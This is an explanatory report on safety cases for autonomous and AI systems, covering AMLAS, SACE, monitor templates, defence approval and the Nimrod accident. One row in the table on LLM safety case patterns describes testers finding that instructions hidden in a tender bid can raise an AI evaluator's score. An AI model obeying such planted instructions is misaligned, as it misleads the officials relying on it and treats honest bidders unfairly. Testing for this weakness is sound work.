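The paper does not include the calculation behind these figures. A car braking gently at 3 metres per second squared needs the full 80 metres to stop from 79 km/h, so SR1 implies a maximum speed. At 30 frames a second, SR2 would permit an average of 18 false detections a minute, and the car would be safe only if its decision software ignored isolated ones. The 95 per cent in SR1 must apply to each sign separately. If testers averaged it over all signs, a detector that completely missed one sign in twenty could still pass.

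In stage 2, the developers translate these requirements into measurable requirements for the model. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The model must score at least 0.90 and maintain that score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

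The step from metres to this score is a weak point in the example. Suppose the car judges distance only from a sign's apparent size. If a sign 80 metres away is ten pixels wide and the detector draws a box nine pixels wide, the sign will seem almost 9 metres too far away. That breaks SR3, yet the box overlaps the sign well. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that boxes that score too low would also break SR3. The safety argument needs the reverse, that any position error above 1.2 metres would make the model fail on this score.

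Stage 3 sets requirements for the data under four headings:

| Property | Requirement | How the example answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images represent what the car's camera will see | A different camera took them, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Relevance | All the signs occur on British roads | The images come from Germany, so the team must remove irrelevant signs |
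| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something partly hides it | The team trained the labellers and checked a random sample |
| Balance | Every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed limit signs |
| Completeness | The samples cover every viable combination of conditions | Heavy rain was too rare, so the team added synthetic images |

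The conditions in the example allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Some will not be viable, but a data set could contain plenty of rain and plenty of glare and still have no damaged signs with rain and glare together. Merging the wildlife warnings also fails to meet the balance requirement as written. This hardly matters for stop signs, but the team should either change the requirement or explain the exception.

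In stage 4, the developers choose YOLO, a widely used object detection model, and start from a network already trained for an autonomous truck. They produce many candidates and select the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. The log records their reasons, so this pattern preserves rationale that developers might otherwise forget.

Stage 5 uses data that the developers have not seen, plus images of difficult but realistic conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. In the example, the score drops below 0.90 when simulated fog passes 0.5 on the test's scale. A tool called DeepCert can also prove that fog below a given level will not change the classification of any image in the verification set. The developers still have to work out what thickness of real fog corresponds to 0.5, and the proof does not cover signs outside the set. Formal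 proof takes too much computation for many of the large networks that industry uses.

The car's computer needs a compact version of the model, which stores numbers less precisely and may perform worse, so in stage 6 the developers repeat the verification on that computer. They also plan how to monitor the detector in use and what the car will do if the detector stops meeting its requirements, such as switching to another component.

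AMLAS mainly suits supervised learning, where people label the training examples. Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models from their scope. They also leave open how to set precise safety metrics and how to justify the data requirements, the hardest steps in the stop sign example.

### From one component to the whole vehicle

AMLAS assumes that the system's engineers have given the component the right requirements. Suppose a lorry has knocked down the stop sign at a junction. The detector could meet all three requirements, because there is no sign to find, while the car drives into crossing traffic. York's companion method, SACE, deals with the whole system and its surroundings. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work into eight stages:

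1. Define what the system will do autonomously, where, and in which scenarios.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios by studying its decisions and its interactions with the environment.
3. Write a safe operating concept, the requirements and limits that keep those scenarios under control.
4. Derive safety requirements from the concept.
5. Justify the design at each tier.
6. Find and manage hazardous failures at each tier.
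7. Show that the system remains safe outside its defined operating context.
8. Verify the system.

The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It divides into a claim about operation within the defined context and a claim about operation outside it. If the defined context for a driverless car excludes fog above a certain density, the developer must show that the car detects when the fog is getting too thick, handles the transition safely and has a strategy for minimising risk, such as pulling over. A conventional safety case can often restrict the system's use and rely on an operator to obey the restriction, whereas a driverless car has to detect for itself when the restriction applies.

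SACE attaches assurance claim points to the operating context, the list of hazardous scenarios and the safe operating concept, so each needs its own confidence argument, whereas the ALARP pattern treats the hazard list only as context. Below the top level, SACE reuses the tiered structure of the York software patterns down to individual components. AMLAS can then be applied to the components that use machine learning.

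SACE depends on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe". That definition is hard to settle, because people may tolerate less risk from a driverless car than from a human driver, and a car that prevents some accidents may cause others. SACE also does not cover legal and ethical questions, groups of cooperating systems, or the safety work operators do after deployment.

### A simpler checker for a learned component

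Developers may be unable to show that a learned component is reliable enough on its own. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, paid Adelard to write arguments for systems that contain such components. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) produced templates for requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and later changes to the system. They describe the templates as scaffolding for the user's own reasoning, so most would count as patterns under the GSN standard.

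In the safety monitor template, guards watch the learned sensor and trigger a recovery action if something goes wrong. The example keeps machine learning out of the guards and the recovery function, so that engineers can assure them by conventional methods. This works only if the engineers can define an operating region that is safe, large enough to be useful, and easier to assure than the sensor itself. Applied to the stop sign detector, the template would require support for these claims:

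| Part | What the developer must show | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sensor | It has the required property, to a stated level of performance | The detector meets SR1 in fog up to the tested limit |
| Environment guard | It detects conditions that the sensor cannot handle | A visibility meter detects thicker fog |
| Health guard | It detects when the model is under stress | Small changes to the image make the model change its answer |
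| Behaviour guard | It detects outputs that break known limits | A map shows a stop sign where the detector reports none |
| Recovery | It returns the vehicle to the safe region in time | The car slows down and stops before the junction |
| Combination | Together, the parts achieve the required property and do not share a cause of failure | Mud on the camera does not also disable the visibility meter |

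The claim about the combination is the most important, because parts that each work can still be unsafe together. A guard could detect every problem but leave the car too little distance to stop. If the guards are too sensitive, the car may brake so often that it causes rear-end collisions. Guards may also miss an error inside the permitted region, such as a detector wavering between two allowed answers.

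To build a health guard, engineers can alter the parts of an image that most affect the model's answer and count how often the answer stays the same. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this method would not work for an environment guard, since a model can give the same wrong answer to many versions of an unfamiliar image.

A possible environment guard uses a confidence value *c* that the model learns to produce alongside its prediction *P*. During training, the program scores *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*, where *T* is the correct answer. Lower confidence moves the scored answer closer to the correct one, so a penalty is added to keep the model from always producing low confidence. Because *c* is not a probability, engineers must set the alarm threshold by testing and repeat the tests after any change to the model.

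If one sensor and its monitor are inadequate, a vehicle can compare several sensors. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90 per cent of objects, a majority of them will detect 99.1 per cent. The calculation depends on the sensors failing independently. If heavy fog blinded all five in 5 per cent of cases, and each still detected 90 per cent overall, the majority would detect only about 95 per cent.

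Adelard collected defeaters for the template at workshops with British defence staff and experts from the United States and Germany. These defeaters included guards that respond too slowly, tests that do not cover the whole safe region, and a guard that relies on the same GPS signal as the sensor. Users can respond by simplifying a guard, gathering more evidence, restricting the claim or changing the argument. The template lists possible responses but cannot show that any of them is enough for a particular vehicle.

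Its companion template for the learned sensor starts with confidence from the development process and updates it with results from real and simulated trials. Simulations can include accidents that would be too dangerous to stage, but their images may be unrealistic. Real trials avoid that problem but are hard to repeat. Someone using both has to justify the weight given to each.

### Frazer-Nash's structure for the same sponsor

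Dstl had earlier commissioned a different argument structure from a team led by the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash. McCloskey and colleagues base it on the four things the York software patterns require at each tier, plus the principle that confidence should match the software's contribution to risk. The structure's nine templates run from the claim that the system is safe, through hazards and requirements, to claims that the tests, analyses and reviews are sufficient.

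The Frazer-Nash structure gives developers an orderly route from hazards to evidence. Adelard's templates cover in more detail how to limit a component that may fail and how to record doubts about the argument. They include one for conventional software that enforces safe limits, which Frazer-Nash suggested as a future way to use AI in critical systems. They also include one for later changes, whereas Frazer-Nash assumed a single, fully autonomous machine that stops learning before it enters service. Adelard's monitor argument could support a hazard claim in the Frazer-Nash structure. Both structures came before JSP 936, the ministry's directive on dependable AI.

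### Road vehicles and evidence from operation

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products that first appeared in 2020, tells developers what a safety case should consider but does not give them a finished argument. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, offer one for road vehicles, drawing on their work at the consultancy Edge Case Research. The top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough for the conditions in which it will operate, and it has three supporting arguments:

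- "Live It Right": the organisation has a sound safety culture and manages safety well.
- "Engineer It Right": the developers identified the hazards and designed, built and tested the system rigorously.
- "Operate It Right": operating restrictions are in place, and hazards occur in practice at the rates that the fault trees predicted.

The third argument is needed because, as with critical aircraft software, testing before launch cannot show that the failure rate is very low. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle has at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles of driving without a fatal crash. Wagner and Carlan instead base the decision to deploy on engineering rigour, validation, safety culture and a commitment to act on feedback, which they call "positive trust balance". This approach is more realistic than demanding proof in advance, but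 other road users bear the remaining risk while the company collects the data.

UL 4600 therefore calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that can reveal when a claim in the safety case may be false. For the stop sign car, a leading indicator could be how often the detector misses signs that appear on a map, and a lagging indicator could be how often the car drives through a stop sign. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the company may have to ground the fleet while it finds the cause. Wagner and Carlan want a "live" safety case that links to current evidence and uses software to identify which claims a change could affect. They acknowledge that building one is difficult and takes time.

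Wagner and Carlan published the top nine levels of their argument but not the templates for the evidence. Much of the published part concerns processes and conformity with standards, so anyone using it has to explain in the lower levels why following those processes and standards makes their particular vehicle safe. Wagner and Carlan suggest the AMLAS patterns for learned components.

### Underwater vehicles and inspection robots

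Corrosion, earth movements and ships' anchors can damage seabed pipelines, as Alif explains in *Model Based Assurance for Autonomous Vehicles*. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme supported work on an underwater vehicle that could inspect them. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the vehicle, which uses the low-cost BlueROV platform and interprets sonar images with neural networks. The vehicle must follow a pipe or cable and avoid obstacles without GPS, despite currents, limited communication and infrequent sensor updates.

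Odu and colleagues report that Hartsell and colleagues built the safety argument from two patterns, ALARP and ReSonAte. ReSonAte uses bowtie diagrams to estimate risk while a system is running. A bowtie diagram has a dangerous event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along the paths. For this vehicle, the event might be getting too close to a rock, with a missed sonar return as one cause and a collision as one consequence. Obstacle avoidance is a barrier between them.

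Combining the two patterns lets the argument account for risk that changes during a mission. A barrier that works well in calm water may be much weaker in a strong current, so a single risk figure from before the mission could be misleading. The argument also depends on the sonar networks, which researchers verified along with parts of the complete control loop. During operation, they also used calculations to predict where the vehicle could go under uncertain conditions. Vanderbilt University's *ALC Toolchain* links the GSN argument to system models and evidence, so a reader can trace a claim to its support.

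Inspection robots do similar work on land, in the air and in nuclear plants. In *Towards Patterns for a Reference Assurance Case for Autonomous Inspection Robots*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose patterns based on the robot's mission, so that robots with similar missions could share much of an argument. They describe the patterns as initial proposals and expect to support claims with several methods, including formal verification, simulation and physical experiments. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) presents a way to regenerate GSN arguments when verification results change, using a nuclear inspection robot as its example.

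### Templates for general AI systems

A stop sign detector has a known task, whereas developers of a large language model discover many of its abilities after training, and its behaviour can vary with the wording of a request. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates for such systems. A safety case writer chooses a type of claim, such as a limit on what the system may do or a statement of its capabilities, and then selects a type of argument and suitable evidence. For instance, a comparative argument could use test results and operational records. The categories may overlap.

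Four patterns combine these parts to address problems that older patterns do not handle well. The paper's case study, a government AI system that evaluates tenders, can illustrate all four, although the details below are hypothetical.

| Pattern | Problem it addresses | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Developers find abilities and failures only by testing the finished system | Testers find that instructions hidden in a bid can raise its score, and add a claim that the system resists them |
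| Marginal risk without ground truth | There is no agreed correct answer to test against | Officials compare the system's errors and disagreements with those of human evaluators |
| Continuous evolution | The system or its underlying model changes after approval | A supplier updates the language model, so officials repeat the tests before using the new version |
| Threshold-based risk acceptance | Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable | Officials withdraw the system if its rate of serious errors exceeds a limit |

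The comparative pattern is useful where nobody knows the right answer, but it can show only that the AI system is no worse than the existing human or automated process. If human evaluators already favour large companies, a system with the same bias could pass. Lee and colleagues note that the existing process may never have gone through certification. A developer who uses this pattern should therefore also argue that the existing process is acceptable.

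The update pattern helps only if the owner knows about the update. Many organisations use models from outside suppliers, who can change them without notice. The evidence may then describe a model that is no longer running, which is a harder version of the configuration problem in modular safety cases. A contract that requires notice of changes, or a fixed version of the model, would make the argument easier to maintain.

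### Which methods have reached real use

AMLAS has the best record of use. Paterson and colleagues report that a team applied it to an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, which is in clinical trials and clinical use. Deployment revealed that the system could correctly classify a case as cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had not identified. This led the team to reconsider the hazard analysis behind stage 1, which is good evidence that the method can accommodate new hazards after deployment.

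Other researchers have applied AMLAS to AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis, and to automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. The sepsis team found the first two stages especially difficult, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which recommendations could be unsafe. In the braking study, researchers independent of AMLAS's creators combined the method with simulation. Some of the creators helped apply all six stages to a wildfire alert system, where the main hazards were missing a real fire and reporting a false one. These cases show that AMLAS works outside the stop sign example, but Paterson and colleagues do not report a comparison with another method, and they are still evaluating its effectiveness.

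Companies that develop driverless vehicles also use safety case frameworks. Uber's self-driving division was the first, according to Wagner and Carlan, and Aurora adopted its framework after buying the division in 2021. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published one of its own. Wagner and Carlan match their three arguments to parts of both companies' frameworks, but this similarity does not show that either company used theirs. They do not name a vehicle in service whose safety case came from the Open Autonomy framework.

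Most of the remaining methods have not gone beyond examples and demonstrations. York included short examples in its SACE guidance and promised fuller case studies. Adelard offered its templates as a basis for discussion, and in 2019 Frazer-Nash was still looking for projects to demonstrate its structure on. In Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV2 Autonomy*, the underwater vehicle follows a randomly generated pipeline in a simulation, using simulated sonar. Abeywickrama and colleagues made an initial application of their patterns to a robot that inspects road verges.

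## Safety arguments in the approval of defence systems

In British defence, the company that builds a system writes much of its safety argument, but only a person whom the Ministry of Defence holds accountable for the risk can decide that the system is safe enough. The usual test is whether the risks to life are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The pattern that produced 23 claims for the industrial press is based on the same principle.

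For military aircraft, the accountable person is normally an officer called an aviation duty holder. A contractor that flies military-registered aircraft has an accountable manager instead. The ministry both creates and regulates the risk, so it keeps its regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), separate from the people who buy and fly aircraft. The MAA's *RA1205 Issue 8* requires a safety case for every "air system" on, or destined for, the military register. An air system is an aircraft and the ground systems vital to its safe operation.

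The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* divides the life of this safety case into four stages:

| Stage | Owner of the safety case | What the owner must show | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline business case | The official responsible for the purchase | People will be able to manage the aircraft's safety throughout its life | Reviews and endorses a report |
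| Full business case | The same official | How the project identified its safety requirements and will show that it has met them | Reviews and endorses a report |
| Test flying | The duty holder or accountable manager for the tests | The aircraft is safe for the tests | Formally accepts a report and activates the aircraft on the register |
| Service | The duty holder or accountable manager who will operate it | The aircraft is safe for its intended operations | Formally accepts a report and changes the aircraft's category on the register |

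The argument therefore influences whether a project is funded, well before the first flight. Once the aircraft is in service, the duty holder can use the same argument to judge whether a new mission is safe or how much a missing piece of evidence matters.

### What a contractor has to argue

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), better known as Defence Standard 00-056, sets safety requirements for contractors. The current issue, from October 2023, changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall" to avoid commercial disputes about what was compulsory. The ministry can still tailor or waive clauses for a particular contract.

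A contractor must supply a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The standard leaves the choice of methods to the contractor, who must justify them. Several of its other requirements affect the argument directly:

- The evidence must be diverse, so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument.
- The engineering work must be capable of finding counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system might not meet its safety requirements.
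- Where evidence falls short, the safety case report must explain why the ministry should operate the system anyway and how it can reduce the remaining risk.
- If the contract calls for one, a short "command summary" must give the assumptions and limits to whoever manages the risk in service.

Many patterns do not fully cover the requirement about counter-evidence. The ALARP pattern, for instance, has no branch for counter-evidence, so a contractor who only filled in that pattern would not comply.

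Some suppliers know too little about how the forces will use their product to argue that it is safe. The second part of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) gives the example of an off-the-shelf winch. Its maker can state its load limit and warn that it might trap a hand or lock under load, but may not know whether a ship will use it to take on stores or to lower a lifeboat. The maker can therefore supply a summary of the safety information. The lifeboat's engineers use this summary in their own safety case and might add a guard to protect the crew's hands. The summary serves much the same purpose as the argument fragment for the Scania fuel estimator.

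The ministry also advises on which arguments to prefer. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* gives a general order of merit, which resembles the preferences of Bishop and colleagues but adds reviews. Suppose a contractor claims that a munition cannot fire while its safety pin is in place:

| Rank | Type of argument | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic | Measurements show that the pin physically blocks the firing mechanism |
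| 2 | Probabilistic | In 3,000 independent trials, the munition never fired |
| 3 | Review | Independent engineers examined the design, and records show that their reviews usually find such faults |
| 4 | Qualitative or indirect | Competent staff followed the approved design process |

The 3,000 trials would show with 95 per cent confidence that the munition fires no more than about once in 1,000 attempts. That might be far too often for a weapon that soldiers carry. The measurements, however, could rule out the failure altogether if every pin matches the one the engineers measured.

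The order ranks types of argument, not the quality of their data. A calculated failure rate ranks above an expert's review, but it is worth less if nobody has compared it with the maintenance records. The ministry also wants the diagram early in a project, when many claims still rest on assumptions. Engineers should then replace the assumptions with test and analysis results, so the diagram also shows what work remains.

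### From safe flying to a pilot's logbook

The MAA gives safety case owners no template, because they could fill one in without thinking critically. Instead, it offers a worked example of the reasoning, which its staff drew in PowerPoint, and warns readers not to use it as a template. The MAA thinks a team that includes operators and maintainers will build a stronger argument than one expert in safety case software.

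The example starts from the claim that an air system is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. The owner has to define each part of that claim before arguing for it. Even "air system" is ambiguous, since some aircraft in a fleet may carry equipment that requires extra training. The example then splits the claim into two parts, that the aircraft is safe to operate (its airworthiness) and that people are operating it safely, and develops only the second.

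Safe operation depends on where the crew fly and how. The branch about how they fly has claims about orders and procedures, about authorisation and supervision, and about competent aircrew. One claim in the orders branch is that the orders mitigate the hazards. This relies on an assumption that someone has identified every credible hazard, and the MAA requires the owner to justify that assumption elsewhere in the safety case. The aircrew branch continues down to evidence:

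| Claim about the aircrew | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Everyone is either qualified or learning under qualified instructors | Approvals of the training courses, instructors' certificates and training records |
| Everyone keeps up the minimum recent practice, called currency | Logbooks, allocated flying hours, aircraft availability, simulator certificates and the squadron's tracking tool |
| Everyone undergoes periodic assessment | Orders that require the assessments, and reports from check flights |

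The wording of the qualification claim shows why the MAA wants people to think through each step. It is true, and evidence can support it. The shorter claim "All aircrew are qualified" sounds better but would be false in any unit that trains new crew.

The currency claim needs several kinds of evidence because each kind is incomplete on its own. Suppose a squadron has 20 pilots who each need 15 hours of flying a month, or 300 hours in total. If the annual plan allows only 250 hours a month, the claim fails even if the pilots keep their logbooks well. If the plan allows 320 hours but half the aircraft are under repair, the claim probably still fails. And 300 hours of routine transport flights would not keep pilots in practice at night landings, so the MAA wants the minimum to reflect particular skills as well as hours.

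The example also cites the supervisors' regular logbook checks, because a logbook is useful evidence only while someone keeps it accurate. The MAA remarks that evidence includes "verbs as well as nouns", meaning activities as well as documents. An author who fills a pattern's evidence slots with document titles could easily leave out the activities.

The assessment claim is flawed because it requires only that aircrew undergo assessment, so a pilot who failed every check flight would satisfy it. A table earlier in the manual has the better wording "periodically assessed as competent". Anyone who copied the worked example despite the MAA's warning would copy the weaker claim.

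### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed from a tank through a relief valve while the Nimrod was refuelling in the air. The fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and enter a compartment containing a hot-air duct. In his later speech *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) put the temperature of the pipes at 400 degrees and traced the danger to poor design and modifications from the 1960s onwards. The valve and the duct had worked as their designers intended. There was at least an even chance that no part of the aircraft had failed, so an analysis that considered only broken components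 could have missed the accident.

New regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002. BAE Systems prepared the Nimrod's, which was complete by 2005 and should have been the best chance to find the danger. The Military Aviation Authority lists what went wrong:

| What the safety case claimed or left out | The facts |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in the compartment | The compartment had neither detection nor suppression |
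| The crew used the hot-air duct only to start the engines | They used it routinely in flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |
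| It did not identify the danger from the relief valve just ahead of the compartment | Crews had already seen the valve release fuel during refuelling, and fuel had re-entered the fuselage further back |

The leak rate was far too optimistic. If the figure applied to each aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, equivalent to more than 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously.

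Aircrew could have corrected the statement about the duct, and mechanics the ones about insulation and leaks. But operators at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, did not know that the original safety case existed, and the full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. The errors were false statements about the aircraft, not faults in the layout of the argument, so a neat goal structure could have contained all of them.

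Reviewers could also see that the work was unfinished, because the contractor's baseline reports left 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified. Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. According to The Independent, Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately withheld the scale of the hazard from its customer and that the ministry also bore substantial responsibility.

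Haddon-Cave found similar weaknesses in other safety cases. Outside consultants wrote them at great length, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He proposed calling them "Risk Cases". According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, each was to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

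### What changed after the review

The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in December 2009. Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the new aviation authority, the duty holders and the new approach to safety cases in *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued the same day as the government's response or shortly before it took effect.

The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) adds that the government promised to change how the ministry managed airworthiness and dealt with industry.

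The current rules for aircraft address several of the criticisms. A named person owns each safety case and reports on it every year. Operators and maintainers must help write and revise it, and someone independent must check it. The name "Risk Case" did not last, and the MAA still uses the term "safety case".

The arguments in safety cases took longer to improve. Audits by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) found that people still understood safety cases poorly, especially when buying new aircraft, and that many safety cases only collected evidence without connecting it to the claim. Kelly had described this fault in 2003. The MAA commissioned a study, which in October 2016 recommended basing safety cases on an explicit argument. The MAA's *NAA 19/13* then introduced new rules and the first edition of the manual, about ten years after the review.

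Personal responsibility remains central to the Ministry of Defence's wider policy. In the foreword to *Defence Safety Management System (SMS)* (September 2026), the ministry's director of safety says that the Defence Secretary relies on commanding officers and line managers to apply the policy.

### Artificial intelligence under JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to all British defence projects that include AI. Version 1.1 came out in November 2024, and the ministry undertook to review it at least every two years. JSP 936 adds to the existing safety rules, so a safety-related AI system may also have to comply with Defence Standard 00-056.

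JSP 936 does not prescribe a structure for the argument, but it does specify much of what the argument has to cover:

- Developers must look for hazards that the AI introduces, including failures in its data, and pass them to the engineers responsible for the whole system.
- Where nobody can trace a requirement into a learned model, developers must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet its intent.
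- Tests must cover the conditions in which the AI is meant to work, including the boundaries, and developers must demonstrate safe behaviour beyond them.
- Suppliers who use other companies' software must argue convincingly that it has not undermined confidence in the AI.
- The assurance must consider how an enemy might push the AI outside its intended conditions.

Training data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, the same four properties AMLAS uses. A team could therefore use the AMLAS patterns, or the templates Dstl commissioned, to organise much of this evidence.

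Teams may argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. The ministry's example is software that plans vehicle routes, which should fail no more often than human planners did. Comparing failure rates can miss a difference in how failures occur. Suppose human planners and the software both choose a dangerous route once in 1,000 journeys. The humans' mistakes would probably be scattered, whereas the software could send every truck in a convoy into the same flooded valley. The software's worst day would then be much worse, so the argument also needs a claim about failures that happen together.

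Developers must also decide what the system should do when it fails. Stopping is often the safe choice on a civilian road, but the Wildcat team pointed out that the enemy might capture a stationary military vehicle. JSP 936 calls for careful thought on whether a system should "fail safe" or keep operating. In some applications the assurance will be too uncertain, and the ministry then forbids the use of AI.

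The ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It says teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. This is realistic, but it means that adopting JSP 936 does not by itself show that a project meets every requirement.

### American and Australian practice

The US military's main system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012 and was amended in 2023. It is built around a risk matrix and does not require a structured argument from a top claim down to evidence. Engineers assign each hazard one of four severity categories and one of six probability levels, the lowest of which is for eliminated hazards. The matrix converts the two ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk, and more senior officials have to accept the higher risks.

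A hazard that could kill someone is classed as a serious risk if its probability is "remote" but as a medium risk if its probability is "improbable". A programme manager can accept a medium risk, while a serious one goes to a more senior executive. A probability estimate that is too low, like the one for the Nimrod's fuel couplings, could therefore make the hazard look smaller and send the decision to someone more junior. A safety case would not prevent that mistake, but it would state the reason for the estimate so that a reviewer could examine it.

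The two approaches can be used together. Britain's standard has an annex on adopting MIL-STD-882E, and contractors who use another standard have to identify and fill any gaps between it and the British requirements. In the United States, DARPA's ARCOS programme tried to bring assurance cases into software certification.

Australian military aviation relies more on recognised civil standards but leaves room for safety arguments. In April 2026, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority's *Revision to Defence Aviation Safety Design Requirements Manual (DASDRM)* announced a new chapter on airborne electronic hardware. Developers must assess the hardware's complexity early. The authority endorses DO-254, the hardware counterpart of DO-178C, but also allows alternatives it has approved. A developer who proposes an alternative would have good reason to write an explicit argument, because the authority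 needs a basis for judging whether the alternative gives as much assurance as DO-254.

### Secrecy, changing missions and military need

Secrecy can prevent reviewers from seeing the evidence for a claim. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) advises that regulators, other government departments and authorised public representatives should generally be able to inspect unclassified safety documents. But foreign export controls may prevent a contractor from showing evidence to an auditor, and under JSP 936 a model trained on secret data is at least as secret as the data. A reviewer without clearance may then be able to read a claim but not check it, like a certifier who sees only a module's interface. Defence Standard 00-056 requires contractors to warn the ministry of such restrictions as early as possible, so that they can look for a solution together, such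 as a non-disclosure agreement.

Military missions also change more than airline routes do. Suppose a helicopter has a safety case for daytime flights over desert, and its commander wants to land it on ships at night. Much of the engine evidence may still apply, but salt water brings new hazards, and the currency claim now has to cover night landings on a moving deck. If the existing argument and evidence support the new mission, the owner can widen the stated context. Otherwise, the owner has to revise the argument and find more evidence.

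The MAA suggests a separate module for especially risky activities, such as refuelling in the air or flying with night-vision equipment, because one large argument can obscure the precautions these activities need. It notes that many accident inquiries have found this problem. Two organisations that fly the same type of aircraft in different ways also need separate safety cases, although they can share evidence.

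Commanders sometimes accept a risk because the mission is important. The duty holder first reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, then decides what "acceptably safe" means by weighing the remaining risk against the benefit. When operationally necessary, the ministry may also reject a safety modification or restrict how the forces use equipment, with the aim of restoring safety as soon as possible. A civil standard might require a safety feature that would be unacceptable in combat, such as an automatic shutdown that left a warship unable to defend itself.

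An honest author states the size of a risk separately from the reason for taking it. Engineers can provide evidence that a missing shutdown raises the chance of a fire, but they cannot show that a mission is worth the added risk. If the author combines the two in a single claim that the ship is "acceptably safe", a later commander with a less important mission might take the same risk without noticing it.

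Projects also sometimes go ahead with incomplete safety information, under temporary limits on use. Under the ministry's procedure, the responsible official considers how users will learn of the limits, who will enforce them, and whether they create new hazards or interact badly with each other. For example, a low speed limit and a ban on night driving might each be sensible for a supply truck, but together they could leave it stranded in a dangerous area at dusk.

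Defence Standard 00-056 describes a naval support vessel that controls uncrewed vehicles on the surface, under the water and in the air. Each type of vehicle has its own safety information and safety case report, and engineers can build a further safety case for the combination that the navy deploys. Three types allow seven combinations, and the number grows quickly when the quantity of vehicles or their software versions also vary. As with modular avionics, engineers can reuse the separate arguments, but they still have to examine how the vehicles affect one another. For example, an aircraft and a boat that can each return safely to the ship on its own could collide if both lost contact and headed for the same recovery point.

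## How patterned arguments mislead and how reviewers find the faults

The Nimrod safety case contained false statements about the aircraft, but an argument can also mislead when all its evidence is accurate. A pattern can make this harder to notice, because readers who recognise the structure may assume someone has already checked the reasoning.

### A baggage tug with four faults

Suppose an airport wants a driverless tug to pull baggage trailers between the terminal and the aircraft. The tug's maker finds a pattern with the top claim that {System} is safe in {environment}. The pattern divides this into one claim for each identified hazard, and each of those claims ends in evidence. Its written description warns that it suits vehicles with a driver on board. The maker fills it in like this:

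- Top claim: the tug is safe in its operating environment.
- Strategy: argue over each hazard in the hazard log.
- First hazard claim: the tug does not hit people. Evidence: in 200 tests at 15 km/h, it stopped within 4 metres of detecting a dummy.
- Second hazard claim: the tug does not stray onto a runway. Evidence: tests of its map and boundary alarm.

The argument has four faults that a program checking only its structure would miss, because the maker has filled every placeholder and given every hazard claim some evidence.

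| Fault | In the tug's argument | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern used outside its limits | Nobody is on board to brake if the computer fails | Add a claim, with tests, that an independent device stops the tug |
| Missing hazard | The log omits a trailer breaking loose and rolling into an aircraft | Add the hazard, and a claim that the search for hazards was thorough |
| Leap from evidence to claim | The tests used a tug without trailers | Test it with the heaviest load allowed, and limit its speed |
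| Placeholder filled without thought | "Its operating environment" could mean anything | Specify the airport's service roads, by day and night, when free of ice |

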